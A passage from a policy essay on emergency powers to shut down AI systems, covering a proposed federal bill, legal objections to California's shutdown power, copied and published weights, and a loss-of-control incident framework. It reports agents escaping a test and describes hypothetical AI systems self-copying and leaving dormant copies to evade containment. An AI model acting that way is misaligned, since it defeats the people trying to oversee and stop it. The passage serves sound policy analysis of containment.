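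The bill would do little about an incident like the July attack. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and Broadband Breakfast notes that one of the models was unreleased. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude brand-new systems, the kind people understand least. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the secretary might have to learn of an emergency some other way.

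Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill, wants it to pass before the current Congress ends. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

### Objections to a state shutdown power

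The Trump administration mainly objects to slowing AI down at all. Trump has said he won't allow a slowdown and has called the fear that superintelligent AI might threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepts the need for some regulation but has given no specifics. His alternative is an accord he signed in September with the leaders of several AI companies. It includes internal and external reviews, and he describes it as companies policing themselves, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

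This argument against California's proposed cap on AI that builds AI is weaker against an emergency shutdown, because halting one system for two days while it attacks hospitals would barely slow the industry. Self-policing also doesn't help when a developer refuses to act, which is the situation the shutdown power is for.

Congress could still limit California's role through the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced, would block new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The shutdown order might survive, but the wider reports and the outside checks on shutdown plans might not. California could then have the authority to stop a model without a reliable way to learn when it should. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law would.

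AI companies have been fairly quiet about the shutdown power. Johnson reports that Anthropic was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion on issues like independent evaluation, but this doesn't amount to endorsing a state power to shut down its models. Companies will probably worry about mistaken shutdowns, and that worry is reasonable. An official acting on a half-page report could shut down a system that 200 clinics use to check prescriptions, then learn that the developer had already isolated the fault. SB 1047 would have required developers to take account of such disruption to critical infrastructure, and a good law would require the state to do the same.

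A developer might also object on constitutional grounds that the state had taken away its business without a hearing. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in 1981, when it upheld a law that lets federal inspectors close a surface coal mine at once if it poses an imminent danger. The owner doesn't get a hearing first but can get a quick review afterwards. California's legislature could copy this by stating what counts as an emergency and giving the developer a hearing within five days.

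A California order to switch off a model could also switch it off for customers in every other state, which raises a harder legal question. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of it came from farms in other states. But farmers could keep selling that pork elsewhere, whereas a full shutdown would leave a hospital in Ohio without its software. An order limited to the dangerous agents or customers would be easier to defend. Developers might also claim that a model's output is protected speech, and the courts haven't settled that.

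Arnold and Llerena question whether U.S. states can handle national security. Their doubts are a good reason for California to call the federal government first when a foreign government is involved. They are a weaker reason for California to have no power at all, since the federal government may not act.

### Copied and published weights

Every power described so far works only if the developer, or someone the government can find, controls the computers running the model. The table shows how quickly this condition fails.

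| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What an American government could use today |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers, in a test | The developer | A request, or perhaps a governor's emergency order |
| The developer's public service | The developer | Export controls, or perhaps a governor's emergency order |
| Rented American servers, from stolen weights | The cloud company, once someone identifies the account | A search warrant or other court order |
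| A foreign government's computers, from stolen weights | That government | Diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage |
| Thousands of private computers, from published weights | Each computer's owner | Pressure on websites to remove the download |

Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model before its developer finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The website hosting the model could remove it within an hour. But even if 99% of the people who downloaded it then deleted it, 500 people would still have it, and any of them could make more copies.

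In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that somebody could later switch off. The final version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. This largely answered her concern, but it also meant the requirement would not cover copies the developer had given away.

Published weights also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in July. A hospital's security team could use a published model to look for the weaknesses that an attacker with the same model would find.

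Stolen or self-copying models are sometimes easier to deal with than published ones because fewer copies exist. Large models also need powerful computers, and an agent renting servers has to pay someone. The FBI has some experience removing software from other people's machines. In 2021, after hackers attacked Microsoft's Exchange email software, it got a court's permission to delete their access tools from hundreds of American computers. But the FBI knew where those tools were, and a thief could hide a model's weights under any file name on an offline disk.

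*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that when nobody controls an AI system and regaining control would be extremely costly, responders should target what the system needs to keep running, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The response escalates with the severity of the incident. It starts with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then moves to shutting down networks or denying the system computing power, and ends with cutting power to critical infrastructure.

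He distinguishes an AI system deliberately resisting control from an accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can quickly reset. US stock exchanges, for example, usually pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. A cloud company could similarly pause any account whose agents started launching copies of themselves faster than an agreed rate. This would be inexpensive to try, and a false alarm would interrupt one customer's service for only a few minutes.

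An adversary is harder to deal with because it may adapt. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once people restore the networks. Responders would therefore have to remove the threat before relaxing containment. The most drastic options would themselves do great harm. The ideas he lists from earlier RAND research include shutting down the internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a huge area.

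Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification mostly outside his framework and argues that the response should function even if they work poorly. This is reasonable for a circuit breaker but much less convincing for a regional power cut, because a false alarm could kill people on life support. A single developer's report should not be enough for anyone to order one.

Emergency managers have a clear role, even if they know little about AI. One proposal is for governments to prepare for the side effects of containment by strengthening food supplies, medicine supplies and backup power. A state emergency agency can find out how many hours of generator fuel each hospital has and which pharmacies could fill prescriptions without a network. With this information, a governor would know whether a six-hour network shutdown was survivable. Without it, the governor would have to guess how a shutdown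 would affect the public, in addition to guessing about the AI system.

Once a model's weights are public or a foreign government has them, officials can do little beyond managing the consequences. If the model helps people hack, utilities and hospitals have to fix their security weaknesses, keep offline backups and practise working on paper. If it helps people make pathogens, public health agencies need to spot outbreaks early and have treatments and protective equipment ready. This work is familiar, but it would have no obvious end. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years, and state law requires the governor to end an emergency as soon as conditions allow. Published weights may remain available for decades, so the state would have to treat them as a permanent hazard, as it does earthquakes.

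The decision to publish a model is unusually important. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to the precautions each result requires. Under one voluntary Chinese framework the paper describes, a model that crosses a "red line", such as making biological weapons much easier to obtain, could face limits on its release.

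California's proposed baseline standards could include a similar test for models whose developers want to publish the weights. If a model failed, the state or the developer could still keep its weights off the internet. A shutdown order issued a week after publication would affect only the developer's own copies.
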